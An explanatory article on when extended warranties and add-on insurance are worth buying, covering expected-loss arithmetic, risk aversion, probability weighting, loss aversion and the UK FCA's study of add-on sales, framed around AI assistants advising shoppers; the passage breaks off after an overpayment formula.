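# AI Advisers and Misjudged Risk in Extended Warranties and Add-on Insurance

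## When insurance is worth its price

An extended warranty is a paid contract that covers repair or replacement of a product beyond the maker's guarantee. Shops offer extended warranties with televisions, laptops and washing machines, usually at the till or on the checkout page, and often call them "protection plans" or "service plans". Add-on insurance is cover that a business sells alongside another purchase, such as travel insurance with a holiday, damage cover with a hire car, or GAP insurance with a new car. GAP insurance pays the difference between a motor insurer's payout on a written-off car and the car's purchase price or outstanding loan. Whether extended warranties legally count as insurance depends on the place, and Canadian provinces don't treat them consistently, according to the Consumers Council of Canada's *Consumers and Product Insurance Purchase Decisions* (2018). Economically,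 an extended warranty works like insurance because the buyer pays a fixed sum now and someone else bears an uncertain loss later.

Shoppers can now ask an AI assistant whether to buy an extended warranty or add-on insurance. Sellers can also use an assistant to pitch this cover, and an assistant acting as a purchasing agent can accept or decline it for the buyer. Judging how well an assistant does any of these jobs requires a standard for when cover is worth buying, and most of that standard is fairly simple arithmetic.

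### Four numbers

The premium is the price of the cover. The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, which is about the average loss per person across a large group of similar buyers.

Suppose a shop offers a $100 warranty on an appliance that has a 7% chance of failing during the period of cover, and the repair would cost $400. The expected loss is 0.07 × $400 = $28, so the buyer pays $72 more than the expected loss to get rid of the risk.

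The break-even probability is the premium divided by the covered loss, here $100 / $400 = 25%. If the appliance is less likely than that to fail, the warranty costs more than it pays on average. This is probably the most useful of the four numbers for a shopper, who can calculate it from just the warranty price and a rough repair bill, then check whether at least one in four of these appliances breaks.

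The claims ratio is the share of premiums that customers get back as claims. If every buyer in the example faces the same 7% chance, the seller pays out $28 of each $100 it collects, a claims ratio of 28%. Dividing the true probability by the break-even probability (7% / 25%) gives the same figure. Shoppers almost never see a claims ratio, though regulators and insurers watch it closely.

The invented figures are close to real ones. In *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, Abito and Salant (2018) studied television sales at a large US electronics chain. The average failure rate was 7%, and the warranty cost 22% of the television's price. Even if every failure had meant buying a new set, buyers would have broken even on the warranty only at a failure rate of 22%.

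### What risk aversion adds

A policy that loses the buyer money on average can still be a good purchase. Rabin and Bazerman (2019) point out in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* that virtually everyone who buys insurance gives up money on average, because insurers have to cover their running costs and make a profit. People buy it because they are risk averse, meaning they accept a somewhat worse average outcome in return for less uncertainty. Economists usually use expected utility theory to work out how much worse an average outcome a sensible person should accept.

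In expected utility theory, a person attaches a value, called utility, to each level of wealth. To make a risky choice, the person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, because people spend their first dollars on food and rent and later ones on things that matter less. This alone produces risk aversion, since losing a given amount lowers utility more than gaining the same amount raises it.

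Relative risk aversion measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person's wealth rises. If it is 3, which is on the cautious side of what economists tend to assume, halving someone's wealth makes an extra dollar worth eight times as much to them.

Now give the buyer in the example a relative risk aversion of 3 and wealth of $50,000. How much more than $28 should this person pay? The textbook chapter *13.4 Risk Aversion* derives a shortcut for small risks. Write u for utility, m for average wealth after the possible loss, σ² for the variance of the loss and π for the extra amount the person would pay for certainty. The utility of having m − π for sure is roughly u(m) − π·u′(m). The expected utility of keeping the risk is roughly u(m) + ½·u″(m)·σ². Setting the two equal gives

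π ≈ ½ × (−u″/u′) × σ²

and the term in brackets is just relative risk aversion divided by wealth.

The variance is the average squared distance from the expected loss of $28. If the appliance fails, the $400 bill lies $372 above that average. If it does not, the bill of zero lies $28 below. So

σ² = 0.07 × 372² + 0.93 × 28² = 9,687 + 729 = 10,416

π ≈ ½ × (3 / 50,000) × 10,416 ≈ 0.31

For a cautious person with $50,000, this warranty is worth at most $28.31, of which about 31 cents comes from risk aversion. The shop charges $100.

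The answer is so small because a $400 bill barely changes how much the next dollar matters. With relative risk aversion of 3, an extra dollar is worth about 2.4% more to someone with $49,600 than to someone with $50,000, so insuring against the bill has little benefit.

### The house fire

PropertyCasualty360's *Strategies for a hassle free home insurance claim* (2024) reports that the average home insurance claim for fire and lightning was $83,991 in 2018 to 2022, according to the Insurance Information Institute, a US industry body. Suppose a household has $150,000, most of it in the house, and faces a 0.3% yearly chance of an $84,000 fire (the wealth and the probability are again invented). The expected loss is $252 a year. After the fire, the household would have $66,000 left, and an extra dollar would be worth nearly twelve times as much to it as before.

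The shortcut formula breaks down for losses this large, so the calculation has to use the utility function itself, which at a relative risk aversion of 3 is −1/(2w²) for wealth w. It puts the most this household should pay at about $928, or 3.7 times the expected loss. If the insurer charges $900, the comparison looks like this:

| | Appliance warranty | Fire policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's wealth | $50,000 | $150,000 |
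| Covered loss | $400 | $84,000 |
| Chance of loss | 7% | 0.3% |
| Expected loss | $28 | $252 |
| Premium | $100 | $900 |
| Claims ratio | 28% | 28% |
| Most the cover is worth | $28.31 | $928 |

The two policies have the same claims ratio, but only one is worth buying. A low claims ratio therefore does not by itself show that cover is a bad purchase, though it does suggest that a cheaper policy should be possible. Whether cover is worth buying depends mostly on the size of the loss relative to what the buyer owns. In the shortcut formula, making the loss ten times as large multiplies the expected loss by ten but the variance by a hundred, so the extra amount worth paying grows much faster than the fair price. In *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970) defined "size-of-risk aversion" as paying a larger percentage above the fair price to insure larger risks.

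Rabin and Bazerman similarly advise people to stop buying extended warranties and other cover against losses they could afford, but to keep insuring against life-changing losses, such as liability for seriously injuring someone with a car.

### Rabin's calibration argument

Being more cautious than a relative risk aversion of 3 implies would commit a person to other choices that are hard to defend. This is a problem for the obvious objection that some people are that cautious and economists shouldn't tell them otherwise.

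Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, considered someone who, at any level of wealth, would turn down a coin toss that would lose them $100 or win them $110. Many people would do the same. If expected utility theory explains this caution, that person must also turn down a coin toss that would lose them $1,000 or win them any sum, even a billion dollars, but nobody would refuse that bet.

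The logic is easier to follow with a smaller bet. If someone refuses a coin toss to lose $10 or win $11, the theory implies that the $11 above their present wealth is worth no more to them than the $10 below it. So a dollar at the top of that $21 range is worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom. If they would still refuse the bet after each $21 increase in wealth, the value of a dollar falls to at most 10/11 of its previous level each time. By the time they are $200 richer, a dollar is worth less than 40% of what it was at the start, and by $900 it is worth less than 2%. No prize can then make up for a moderate loss, because the extra money is almost worthless to them.

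A buyer with $50,000 of wealth would need a relative risk aversion of about 335 for the warranty to be worth its $100 price. Someone that cautious would turn down a coin flip that might lose them $110, however much they might win.

The result is weaker, but not by enough to matter, if the person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. Rabin shows that a risk-averse person who turns down a coin toss to lose $100 or win $105 whenever they have less than $350,000 would, with $340,000, also turn down a coin toss to lose $4,000 or win $635,670. Switching to another theory does not automatically solve the problem, because Safra and Segal (2006) show in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to many of the alternatives.

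Real insurance choices do imply values this high. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* examined the flood insurance decisions of over 100,000 US households. More than 94% chose one of the two lowest deductibles on offer (a deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays). Expected utility alone could explain those choices only if the median household had a relative risk aversion of 108. Another explanation seems much more likely. Rabin suggests loss aversion, which means feeling a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and the habit of looking at each risk in isolation. There is also good evidence that buyers misjudge the chance of failure, which may explain some of these choices.

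Judging risks one at a time costs people money. Suppose someone turns down twenty warranties like the one in the example over the years. They save $2,000 in premiums and should expect to spend $560 on repairs. They would end up worse off only if at least six of the twenty appliances failed, and the chance of that is about 1 in 500 if the failures are independent.

### Good reasons to buy small cover

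A small policy can still be worth buying. The calculation assumed that the buyer's risk is average, that a breakdown costs only the repair bill, and that the buyer can pay that bill without much trouble, but each of these assumptions is false for some people.

A buyer may know that their risk is well above average. A laptop carried to building sites every day is more likely to break than one that sits on a desk, and a seller who charges everybody the same price is undercharging the first laptop's owner. The buyer's risk has to reach the break-even probability of 25%, about three and a half times the average. The contract also has to cover the kind of damage the buyer expects, and it may not. The Consumers Council of Canada found that misunderstandings about what a plan covers were the top source of unsatisfied claims.

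Some plans also save the buyer the trouble of finding a technician and parts. In the Council's survey of 2,000 Canadians who had recently bought a major household item, those who bought cover valued convenience and peace of mind most. A buyer can count convenience as part of the covered loss. At a 7% chance of failure, a $100 premium breaks even when the plan's help is worth about $1,430 per breakdown, so the buyer would have to value the saved trouble at more than $1,000 on top of the $400 repair. Someone whose livelihood depends on the machine might value it that highly, but this is implausible for the owner of a second television. Plans can also fail to provide the expected help. About a quarter of claims in the survey ended unsatisfactorily or with substantial inconvenience, and when the retailer Sears Canada liquidated in 2017, the protection plans it had backed with its own money became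 worthless.

Peace of mind can be a good reason to buy insurance. Even Rabin and Bazerman, who strongly oppose insuring against small losses, accept that a traveller who would be miserable driving an uninsured hire car all holiday may reasonably pay for cover. In the warranty example, peace of mind costs $72. Whether it is worth that is up to the buyer, provided they would still worry after learning that the chance of failure is 7%.

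The strongest reason to buy insurance is a lack of savings. A US Federal Reserve survey (2026) found that 63% of adults would cover a $400 emergency expense with cash or its equivalent. The rest would have to borrow, sell something or go without. For them, the formula should use the money available to them that month instead of $50,000 of wealth.

Ericson and Sydnor (2018), in *Liquidity Constraints and the Value of Insurance*, modelled how the value of insurance depends on access to credit. In their example, a person with no savings and $20,000 a year after tax faces a 70% chance of a large loss and can pay for a policy with a deductible $500 lower. The extra cover has an expected value of $350, and is worth almost exactly that if the person can borrow for free. It is worth $367 at a credit card rate of 20%, and $427 at a payday loan rate of 400%. To someone who can neither borrow nor save,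 it is worth $754, more than the $500 it could pay out, because it works like a loan, replacing one unpayable bill with a series of small payments.

That only works if the buyer pays the premium in small instalments. If the whole premium is due at the start, the result reverses, and as borrowing gets more expensive the cover becomes worth less than its expected value. Extended warranties usually have to be paid for at purchase, when the buyer has just paid for the appliance. So the model supports a plan with monthly instalments much better than it supports the usual warranty paid for in full at the till.

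For a household that lives from month to month, the hypothetical $100 warranty is worth its price only if the household has about $650 a month or less. This assumes that the premium and any repair must both come out of a single month's money, and that relative risk aversion is still 3. With $1,333 a month, roughly the budget of Ericson and Sydnor's example person after premiums, the warranty is worth at most $46. A household with $650 or less may be right to buy a warranty that a rich one should refuse, especially if the appliance is a refrigerator and the household has no cheaper way to replace it.

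Rabin and Bazerman are sceptical even here. They argue that savings are the cheapest protection a household can have, because the same money can pay for a car repair, cover a doctor's bill or prevent an eviction, whereas a warranty covers only one kind of trouble. A family that regularly buys overpriced cover because it has no savings may be spending money it would otherwise have saved. This objection is strong against habitual buying but weaker against a single purchase, because a family that saves $100 today still cannot pay for a $400 repair next month.

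## Why buyers pay too much for small cover

About one in four television buyers in Abito and Salant's data bought an extended warranty. They paid on average $90 or more to insure against an expected loss of at most $28, and ordinary risk aversion can justify only a few cents of the difference.

Researchers have four main explanations for the rest. Buyers may overestimate the chance of a breakdown. They may know the right figure but give a small probability too much weight (probability weighting). They may consider how bad a breakdown would be and ignore how likely it is (probability neglect). Or loss aversion may make the repair bill feel worse than the premium does. An adviser, human or AI, needs to know which explanation applies, because telling buyers the failure rate should correct an overestimate but may do little for someone who ignores failure rates.

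### Belief and weight

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's prospect theory, a model of how people actually make risky choices, includes a formula for probability weighting. In the 1992 version, someone who faces a loss with probability p acts as if the probability were

w(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponent of 0.69 from experiments with gambles that could lose money. An exponent of 1 would leave every probability unchanged. An exponent of 0.69 inflates probabilities below about 38% and shrinks higher ones. The smallest probabilities grow most in proportion to their size, so 1% becomes 4%, while 25% becomes only 29%. Researchers have since fitted similar formulas to the choices of language models.

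Take the $100 warranty again, with its 7% chance of a $400 repair. To keep ordinary risk aversion out of the calculation, let every dollar count the same. Then

0.07^0.69 = 0.160 and 0.93^0.69 = 0.951

w(0.07) = 0.160 / (0.160 + 0.951)^1.449 = 0.160 / 1.164 = 0.137

A buyer who knows the true 7% therefore treats it as 13.7% and will pay up to 0.137 × $400 = $55. That is nearly twice the expected loss but still below the shop's $100 price. If the buyer wrongly believes the chance is 20%, the formula turns it into 25.7%, so the warranty seems worth $103 and the buyer accepts.

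| Most the buyer will pay | Believes 7% | Believes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the probability at face value | $28 | $80 |
| Weights the probability | $55 | $103 |

The buyer accepts the shop's price only when both distortions are present. Correcting the belief about the failure rate lowers the most the buyer would pay to $55, and removing the weighting lowers it to $80, so an adviser who does either stops the sale. But if the shop charged $50, a buyer who knew the true failure rate would still buy the cover.

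### What insurance records show

Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, studied the deductibles that people chose for their home insurance. Most customers bought low deductibles that cost far more than their expected value. In the figures that Abito and Salant quote from Sydnor, many customers paid $100 to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500, although their claim rate was under 5%, so the lower deductible saved them less than $25 a year on average. Probability weighting alone does not explain the $100 price, because the formula turns 5% into 11%, which makes the extra $500 of cover worth $56. For the cover to be worth $100, a customer who weights probabilities this way would also have to believe that the chance of a claim was at least 13%.

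Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied 4,170 US households that had bought both car and home insurance from the same company. They could see the exact menu of deductibles and premiums each household had chosen from, and they estimated each household's chance of a claim.

The menus had more than two options, which let the researchers separate risk aversion from distorted probabilities. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim would pay $50 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. It may be acting as if the chance were 10%, or it may be acting on the correct 5% and be very risk averse. The amount it would pay to go from $500 to $250 distinguishes the two. A household that acts on 10% will pay another $25, because the reduction is half as large, while the risk-averse household will pay only $18.61, because risk aversion matters less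 as the loss gets smaller.

Barseghyan and colleagues estimated that households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance were 11% and a 10% chance were 16%. For a household with a 5% chance, the fair price of cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 is $25. The household would pay about $35 with the estimated risk aversion alone, $56 with distorted probabilities alone, and $75 with both. Risk aversion therefore adds to what the household will pay at these stakes, but much less than distorted probabilities do.

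Tversky and Kahneman's formula also gives 11% for a true chance of 5%, but the agreement is partly luck. The formula gives only 6% for a true chance of 2%, and Barseghyan and colleagues conclude that it fits their data poorly, because the households they studied acted on probabilities that stayed high even as the true chance approached zero.

A bigger problem is that these records don't show why a household acts as if a 5% chance of loss were 11%. It may believe the chance is 11%, or it may know the chance is 5% but weigh it as if it were 11%. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, show that these two households will always make the same choices when there is only one possible loss, as is usually the case in insurance data. They propose looking at people who insure against two different losses. In current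 theories of weighting, the weight on a loss depends on whether it is the worst possible outcome, which gives people a reason to choose equal deductibles on both policies that mistaken beliefs would not. In a simulation of 5,000 customers, the correlation between the two deductibles was 0.70 with weighting and 0.05 with mistaken beliefs. Because the customers were simulated, this result isn't evidence for either explanation.

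### Telling people the failure rate

Experimenters can separate belief from weighting more directly by telling some people the true probability. Abito and Salant did this after studying real purchases.

Their purchase data covered almost 20,000 households that shopped at the electronics chain between 1998 and 2004. They compared televisions that had the same failure rate but different prices. If buyers overestimate the probability of failure, the amount they will pay for a warranty rises in proportion to the television's price. If they are risk averse, it rises faster. Someone who would pay $60 to cover a $400 television with a 5% failure rate would pay $90 for a $600 television in the first case and $101 in the second. The data fitted the first pattern. Buyers acted as if a 5% failure rate were about 12% to 13.5%, depending on the method, and the estimate of risk aversion was indistinguishable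 from zero.

If anything, this estimate understates the distortion. Abito and Salant assumed that every failure costs the buyer a whole new television, which makes warranties look like a better deal than they are. If a repair costs half the price of the television, buyers must be treating a 5% chance of failure as 25%.

They then used the estimated model to simulate removing one cause at a time. If buyers used the true failure rates, the chain would sell over 90% fewer warranties and lose over 90% of its warranty profit, although the price of a warranty would fall by only 4%. If competition instead pushed warranty prices down to cost while buyers kept their distorted probabilities, sales would more than double and buyers as a group would be worse off. The lower price would help existing buyers but also attract many new ones for whom the warranty was still worth less than its price.

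This evidence doesn't settle whether buyers misjudged the probabilities or knew them but weighted them differently when deciding, so Abito and Salant ran online experiments. About 1,000 participants imagined having just bought a $600 television. Some stated the most they would pay for a three-year protection plan and then estimated the chance that the television would need a repair. Others answered the questions in the opposite order. A third group learned from an imaginary "expert friend" that the chance was 5%, and then stated the most they would pay. The 5% figure was realistic, since 4.9% of recently bought televisions in a separate survey of about 500 people had needed a repair.

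Participants who did not get the 5% figure guessed about 14% on average, with a median of 10%. Their median price for the plan was $50, compared with $25 in the group with the expert friend. A 5% chance of losing a $600 television has an expected loss of $30, so the typical informed participant neither overweighted the risk nor put extra value on peace of mind.

In a follow-up with another 916 people, everyone learned the 5% figure and the television cost either $600 or $1,000. On average, participants acted as if the chance were 6.3%. But the quarter who would pay the most, and who are therefore most likely to buy a warranty, acted as if it were 13%. So weighting may persist among buyers even if it mostly disappears from the population. The information still helped the top quarter a great deal, since the corresponding figure without it was about 33%.

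These purchases were hypothetical, made by people earning 40 cents for a few minutes' work, and there was no salesperson. The lack of a salesperson could matter quite a lot, since in the purchase data a customer's chance of buying a warranty was about 12% online and 29% in a store, after adjusting for household and product. But Abito and Salant's early draft of the study, from 2017, contains some evidence that real buyers learn. Each warranty a household had already bought lowered its chance of buying another by about 3 percentage points, which is easier to explain if buyers start with a mistaken belief than if they have a fixed habit of weighting.

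### Do buyers use probabilities at all?

Huysentruyt and Read (2008), in *How Do People Value Extended Warranties?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran two surveys about washing machines, the first with unemployed people queuing at a benefits office in Brussels. The second asked 205 people, some in a similar queue in Antwerp and the others passers-by in London, to consider a three-year warranty on a £240 machine. The warranty's first year overlapped with the manufacturer's guarantee.

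Like the television buyers, these people overestimated the risk. The true chance of a breakdown in the second or third year was 12%, but the median guess was 33% in the first survey and 21% in the second. They also overestimated repair costs. In London, the median guess was £124, while the actual cost was £75.

But these overestimates did not fully explain what people would pay. In the second survey, respondents' own guesses about breakdowns and repair bills implied a median expected loss of £19, yet they considered £40 a fair price and would pay up to £46. People who thought breakdowns were likelier did not reliably offer more. They guessed that shops would charge more, so they understood that the chance of a breakdown affects what a warranty costs to provide, but they didn't seem to use that chance in deciding what the warranty was worth to them.

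Both the expected repair bill and emotions affected what respondents would pay. Huysentruyt and Read asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, their agreement with statements such as that a warranty would give them peace of mind. A one-point increase raised the chance of accepting a warranty at a "fair" price by more than 20 percentage points. Huysentruyt and Read call the overall pattern probability neglect.

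If buyers neglect probability, why did telling them the failure rate halve what Abito and Salant's participants would pay?

The survey evidence that buyers neglect the probability of a breakdown is imprecise. Huysentruyt and Read's estimate implies that someone certain of a breakdown would pay about £30 more for a warranty than someone certain that there would be none, with a margin of error of roughly £39 in either direction. If buyers made full use of the probability, the difference would be the whole repair bill, around £100. So the survey rules out the idea that buyers multiply probability by cost, but they may still give probability some weight. People also give noisy answers when they have to invent a percentage on the spot for a researcher, and noise makes any real relationship look weaker.

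The two teams also tested different things. Huysentruyt and Read compared people whose own guesses differed, whereas Abito and Salant gave a figure to randomly chosen people. Someone might ignore a number they just made up and still use one from a source they trust. Huysentruyt and Read cite an experiment that fits this reading, in which people considering a warranty could ask for any information. They asked mostly about the price and terms, and hardly ever about the chance of a breakdown. In Abito and Salant's experiment, just asking people to estimate the failure rate beforehand lowered the average price they would pay from $73 to $54, although the median stayed at $50.

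The most plausible way to reconcile these findings is that buyers neglect probability by default but use it once someone gives them a credible figure. This is an inference, because Huysentruyt and Read never told their respondents the true probability of 12%. If it is right, an adviser should tell buyers the failure rate without waiting for them to ask.

Huysentruyt and Read themselves doubted that information would help. Besides neglect, they worried that figures would distract people from the peace of mind they wanted, and that no single figure would be correct. If a shop announced a 15% breakdown rate, only people who expected to do worse would buy the warranty, and the rate among buyers would then exceed 15%. This last objection is a problem for a retailer that has to predict its claims, but less so for a shopper, who mainly needs the average for all owners as a starting point. The worry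 about peace of mind is harder to dismiss, because people probably don't feel anxious about an imaginary television, so a hypothetical purchase may not test it.

They instead recommended more competition between warranty sellers, so that buyers could get a good price without doing any arithmetic. In Abito and Salant's model, more competition makes buyers worse off. The disagreement is about how much of buyers' willingness to pay reflects a real benefit. If most of it reflects peace of mind that buyers would still feel after learning the true failure rate, cheaper warranties are good for them. The experiments suggest that for televisions, most of this willingness to pay would disappear once buyers learned that rate.

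### When loss aversion matters

Loss aversion sounds like the obvious explanation for insurance, but in its simplest form it explains nothing here. Suppose a buyer feels a loss λ times as strongly as a gain of the same size. If the premium and the repair bill both feel like losses, the buyer of the $100 warranty compares

λ × $100 with λ × 0.07 × $400

The loss-aversion parameter λ cancels out, so the buyer refuses the warranty however large λ is. Barseghyan and colleagues likewise point out that this kind of loss aversion cannot explain a household's choice of deductible, because every possible outcome is a loss compared with the household's initial wealth.

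Loss aversion raises demand only if the premium does not feel like a loss, which could happen if the buyer folds it into the purchase price. Someone who buys a $600 television with a $100 warranty then thinks of $700 as the price of a television. A repair bill two years later is not part of a larger purchase, so it does feel like a loss. The buyer therefore compares $100 with λ × $28 and accepts if λ is above about 3.6. If the buyer also weights the 7% probability as 13.7%, a λ of 1.8 is enough.

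Jindal (2015), in *Risk Preferences and Demand Drivers of Extended Warranties*, tried to measure how much each of these motives contributes. Over 550 people from an online panel took part, according to INFORMS's *Selling extended warranties through independent firms lowers price* (2015), a press release that Jindal prepared. In one survey, participants saw two washing machines with the price, warranty price, repair cost and failure probability of each. They could choose either machine, with or without its warranty, or buy nothing. In the other survey, they chose a machine first and saw the warranty details only afterwards, as they would in most shops. Jindal varied these figures between choices and used the pattern of choices to separate loss aversion from probability weighting and ordinary risk aversion.

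Loss aversion mattered much more than the other two. In the main analysis of the side-by-side survey, which treats the warranty as part of the purchase and repairs as separate, the average λ was 3.09. That alone is not quite enough for a buyer to pay $100 for the warranty, since 3.09 × $28 is about $87, but combined with probability weighting it would be more than enough.

The prices of real appliance warranties make the result more believable. Jindal's online appendix describes a Midwestern retailer whose four-year warranties cost $118 on average, while the average repair cost $125. The break-even probability is therefore 94%, and even the least reliable type of appliance had a failure rate of only about 40%. Probability weighting cannot help explain this, because the formula turns 40% into 39%. With a λ of 3.09 and the premium folded into the purchase, the same warranty seems worth about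 $150. (Some appliances will break down more than once in four years, so the true gap is probably a bit smaller than these averages suggest.)

There are two reasons to be careful with Jindal's result. First, the participants knew the failure probabilities, so the surveys could not detect the overestimates that Abito and Salant found. According to the press release, such overestimates may also lead people to buy. Second, washing machines fail far more often than televisions, so buyers have less room to overestimate the probability. Loss aversion could easily be the main reason people buy warranties for washing machines, and mistaken belief the main reason they buy them for televisions.

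The other reason is that the estimates depend on the folding, which is an assumption about how people mentally account for prices. In the appendix, the average λ is 2.1 when the warranty price counts separately from the washing machine, and 5.6 under a different assumption about risk aversion. For the two-stage survey, Jindal's model keeps the warranty price separate. By the arithmetic above, loss aversion should then have little effect, unless buyers like having a warranty in itself enough to make up for the price, which Jindal's models allow.

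Another theory is that people measure losses against what they expected to happen. Someone who plans to buy insurance expects to pay the premium, so it doesn't count as a loss. Barseghyan and colleagues tested this theory on their data on deductible choices and rejected it as a complete explanation. It implies that a household acts as if a probability μ were μ + Λμ(1 − μ), where Λ measures the strength of loss aversion. Λ has to be about 3.2 to turn 2% into the 8% they observed. The same Λ would turn 10% into 39%, but households acted as if 10% were 16%.

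### Is weighting a taste or a mistake?

A false belief about failure rates is a mistake, not a preference. Whether it is also a mistake to give a known risk extra weight is more debatable. If a buyer knows that the chance of a breakdown is 7% but hates the thought of one, it is not clear that an adviser should argue. The adviser can help, though, if the buyer is bad at working out what a 7% chance of a $400 bill is worth.

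Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber have argued that much of this overpayment is a mistake. They asked people how sure they were that their own choices were right, and found that those who were less sure responded less to changes in probability. Someone who can't tell what a 7% risk is worth tends to give a middling answer, and so treats small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller.

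In a 2024 paper, Ryan Oprea went further and removed the risk altogether. To apply his idea to the warranty, imagine 100 boxes, of which seven contain a $400 bill to pay and the rest are empty. In the ordinary gamble, a person opens one box at random. In the riskless version, the person pays the average of all 100 boxes, which is $28, for certain. Paying $55 to avoid that $28 is an arithmetic mistake rather than a dislike of risk, because the amount is certain. Oprea's participants misvalued the riskless versions in much the same way as the gambles, which suggests that the difficulty of the calculation causes both errors.

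Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues objected that many of Oprea's participants had misunderstood the task. When they looked only at participants who answered the comprehension questions correctly, they found the usual pattern for gambles but much less of it for the riskless versions. If they are right, people respond to something about risk itself, and the pattern may reflect a taste after all.

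The insurance evidence suggests, though not decisively, that buyers who pay too much are making a mistake. In Huysentruyt and Read's surveys, people who did better on four short arithmetic questions priced warranties closer to the expected loss. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that changes in wording could lead people to make hypothetical insurance choices that violated basic laws of probability. It is difficult to respect a preference that changes with the wording. Abito and Salant argue that most people must want to decide using the true failure rate, because they use it once they have it. That seems right for most of their participants, but the most eager quarter kept inflating the probability after learning it.

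An adviser can often avoid the question. At a price of $100, correcting the buyer's false belief is enough to stop the sale, without challenging their taste for certainty. The dispute matters at prices between $28 and $55, where a buyer who knows the facts may still want the warranty. An assistant could tell that buyer that the expected loss is $28 and leave the decision to them.

### Ignoring rare disasters

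Many American homeowners in flood-prone areas have no flood insurance, even though a standard home policy does not pay for flood damage. If people gave extra weight to every small probability, they would give a flood with a 1% chance each year a weight of 4%, and they would buy too much cover against disasters.

Kahneman and Tversky allowed for this in their original 1979 paper, because they thought people either exaggerate a very unlikely event or ignore it completely. Probability neglect can also produce both mistakes. Huysentruyt and Read cite experiments in which the average price people would pay for insurance hardly changed between risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. If the size of the risk has so little influence, a lot depends on whether the person is thinking about the loss at all. Shop staff mention breakdowns to almost everyone who buys a television, but a homeowner may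 go years without anyone mentioning floods.

People with home insurance can still have too little of it. *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance* examines why US homeowners are underinsured against the total loss of their home. One reason may be that few households learn from experience that their coverage limit is too low. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reports from data on millions of home insurance contracts that damage rarely comes close to the limit.

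Treating a small risk as zero can cost a household far more than an overpriced warranty. If the household in the house-fire example instead faced a 1% yearly chance of an $84,000 flood, its expected loss would be $840 a year, and full cover would be worth up to about $3,030. If it turned down a $1,000 policy because it rounded the 1% down to zero, it would give up about $2,000 of value every year. An adviser could point out that 1% a year adds up to a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage, which is harder to ignore. An assistant that had only learned to talk people out of insurance would save this household $72 on the average appliance warranty but lose it many times that by talking it out of flood cover.

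## How add-on selling turns misjudgment into profit

A buyer who overestimates a risk will overpay only if nobody offers the same cover for less. If buyers could see different shops' warranty prices side by side, competition should push those prices towards the cost of providing the cover, even if every buyer badly misjudged the risk. Add-on selling prevents most of that comparison.

In its first market study, *General insurance add-ons* (2014), the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), described how add-on selling turns misjudgment into profit. The study compared add-on insurance with "stand-alone" insurance, which people buy separately. It covered travel insurance, gadget insurance, GAP insurance, home emergency cover (for urgent repairs to things like boilers and drains) and personal accident insurance (which pays a lump sum for certain injuries).

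### The sale, step by step

By the time a car dealer brings up GAP insurance, the buyer has chosen the car, agreed a price and perhaps arranged a loan. Of the people who bought GAP insurance as an add-on, 59% had not thought about buying it before the day they bought it. For all add-ons the figure was 38%, compared with 15% for stand-alone insurance. These figures come from telephone interviews with 1,070 recent buyers, described in Harris Interactive's *Study into the Sales of Add-on General Insurance Products* (2014). In 72% of add-on purchases, the seller had raised the subject.

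The late offer protects the dealer from rivals, because few car buyers go home to compare GAP policies. Only 17% of people who bought GAP insurance as an add-on had shopped around, according to Harris Interactive, compared with 91% of those who bought it separately. Almost half of the add-on buyers didn't know they could buy it elsewhere. The FCA found no firm that told customers about stand-alone alternatives during an add-on sale.

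A £300 policy also looks small beside a £20,000 car, and smaller still when quoted as a monthly payment. One buyer told the FCA's researchers that gadget insurance cost "the price of a couple of cups of coffee". Three to four months after buying, 69% of add-on buyers could not give a reasonable estimate of what they had paid, compared with 41% of stand-alone buyers.

More than 90% of buyers said they had felt no pressure. But 58% of add-on buyers said that the salesperson had helped them and that they trusted the salesperson's view that they should buy, compared with 29% of stand-alone buyers.

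When buyers pay so little attention to price, a seller can profitably raise it. One firm told the FCA that its personal accident add-on was cheaper than its rivals' products. The firm raised the price significantly, lost a few sales and made more money.

Most of the money goes to the business that makes the sale, known as the distributor. The insurer charges the distributor a wholesale price, and the distributor keeps the rest of what the customer pays. Across 20 add-on products that cost less than £100, insurers kept an average of 23% of the retail price. For some three-year GAP policies, the customer paid more than £360 and the insurer received £44. Distributors had few extra costs, since the customer was already in the shop. One distributor put these costs at £1 for a policy priced between £50 and £60.

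Using limited data, the FCA estimated that distributors of add-on GAP insurance made a pre-tax profit of 62%, compared with 12% for stand-alone distributors, who had to advertise to find customers. The insurers behind the add-on policies made an underwriting profit of about 3%.

### What the five products paid back

The FCA calculated claims ratios from firms' data for 2008 to 2012, although for some products it had only 2012 figures or the firms' own pricing models. It then estimated how much add-on buyers overpaid each year.

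| Product | Claims ratio, add-on | Claims ratio, stand-alone | Add-on sales | Estimated overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 10% | no data | £152m | £76m–£121m |
| Personal accident | under 9% | 15% | £38m | £19m–£36m |
| Home emergency | 25% | 28% | £39m | £7m–£20m |
| Travel | 52% | 42% | £270m | £0–£29m |
| Gadget | no reliable data | no reliable data | £19m | £6m–£11m |
| Total | | | £518m | £108m–£216m |

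The overpayment is the amount by which premiums would have to fall, with claims unchanged, to bring the claims ratio up to a competitive level:

overpayment = premiums × (1 − claims ratio / competitive claims ratio)

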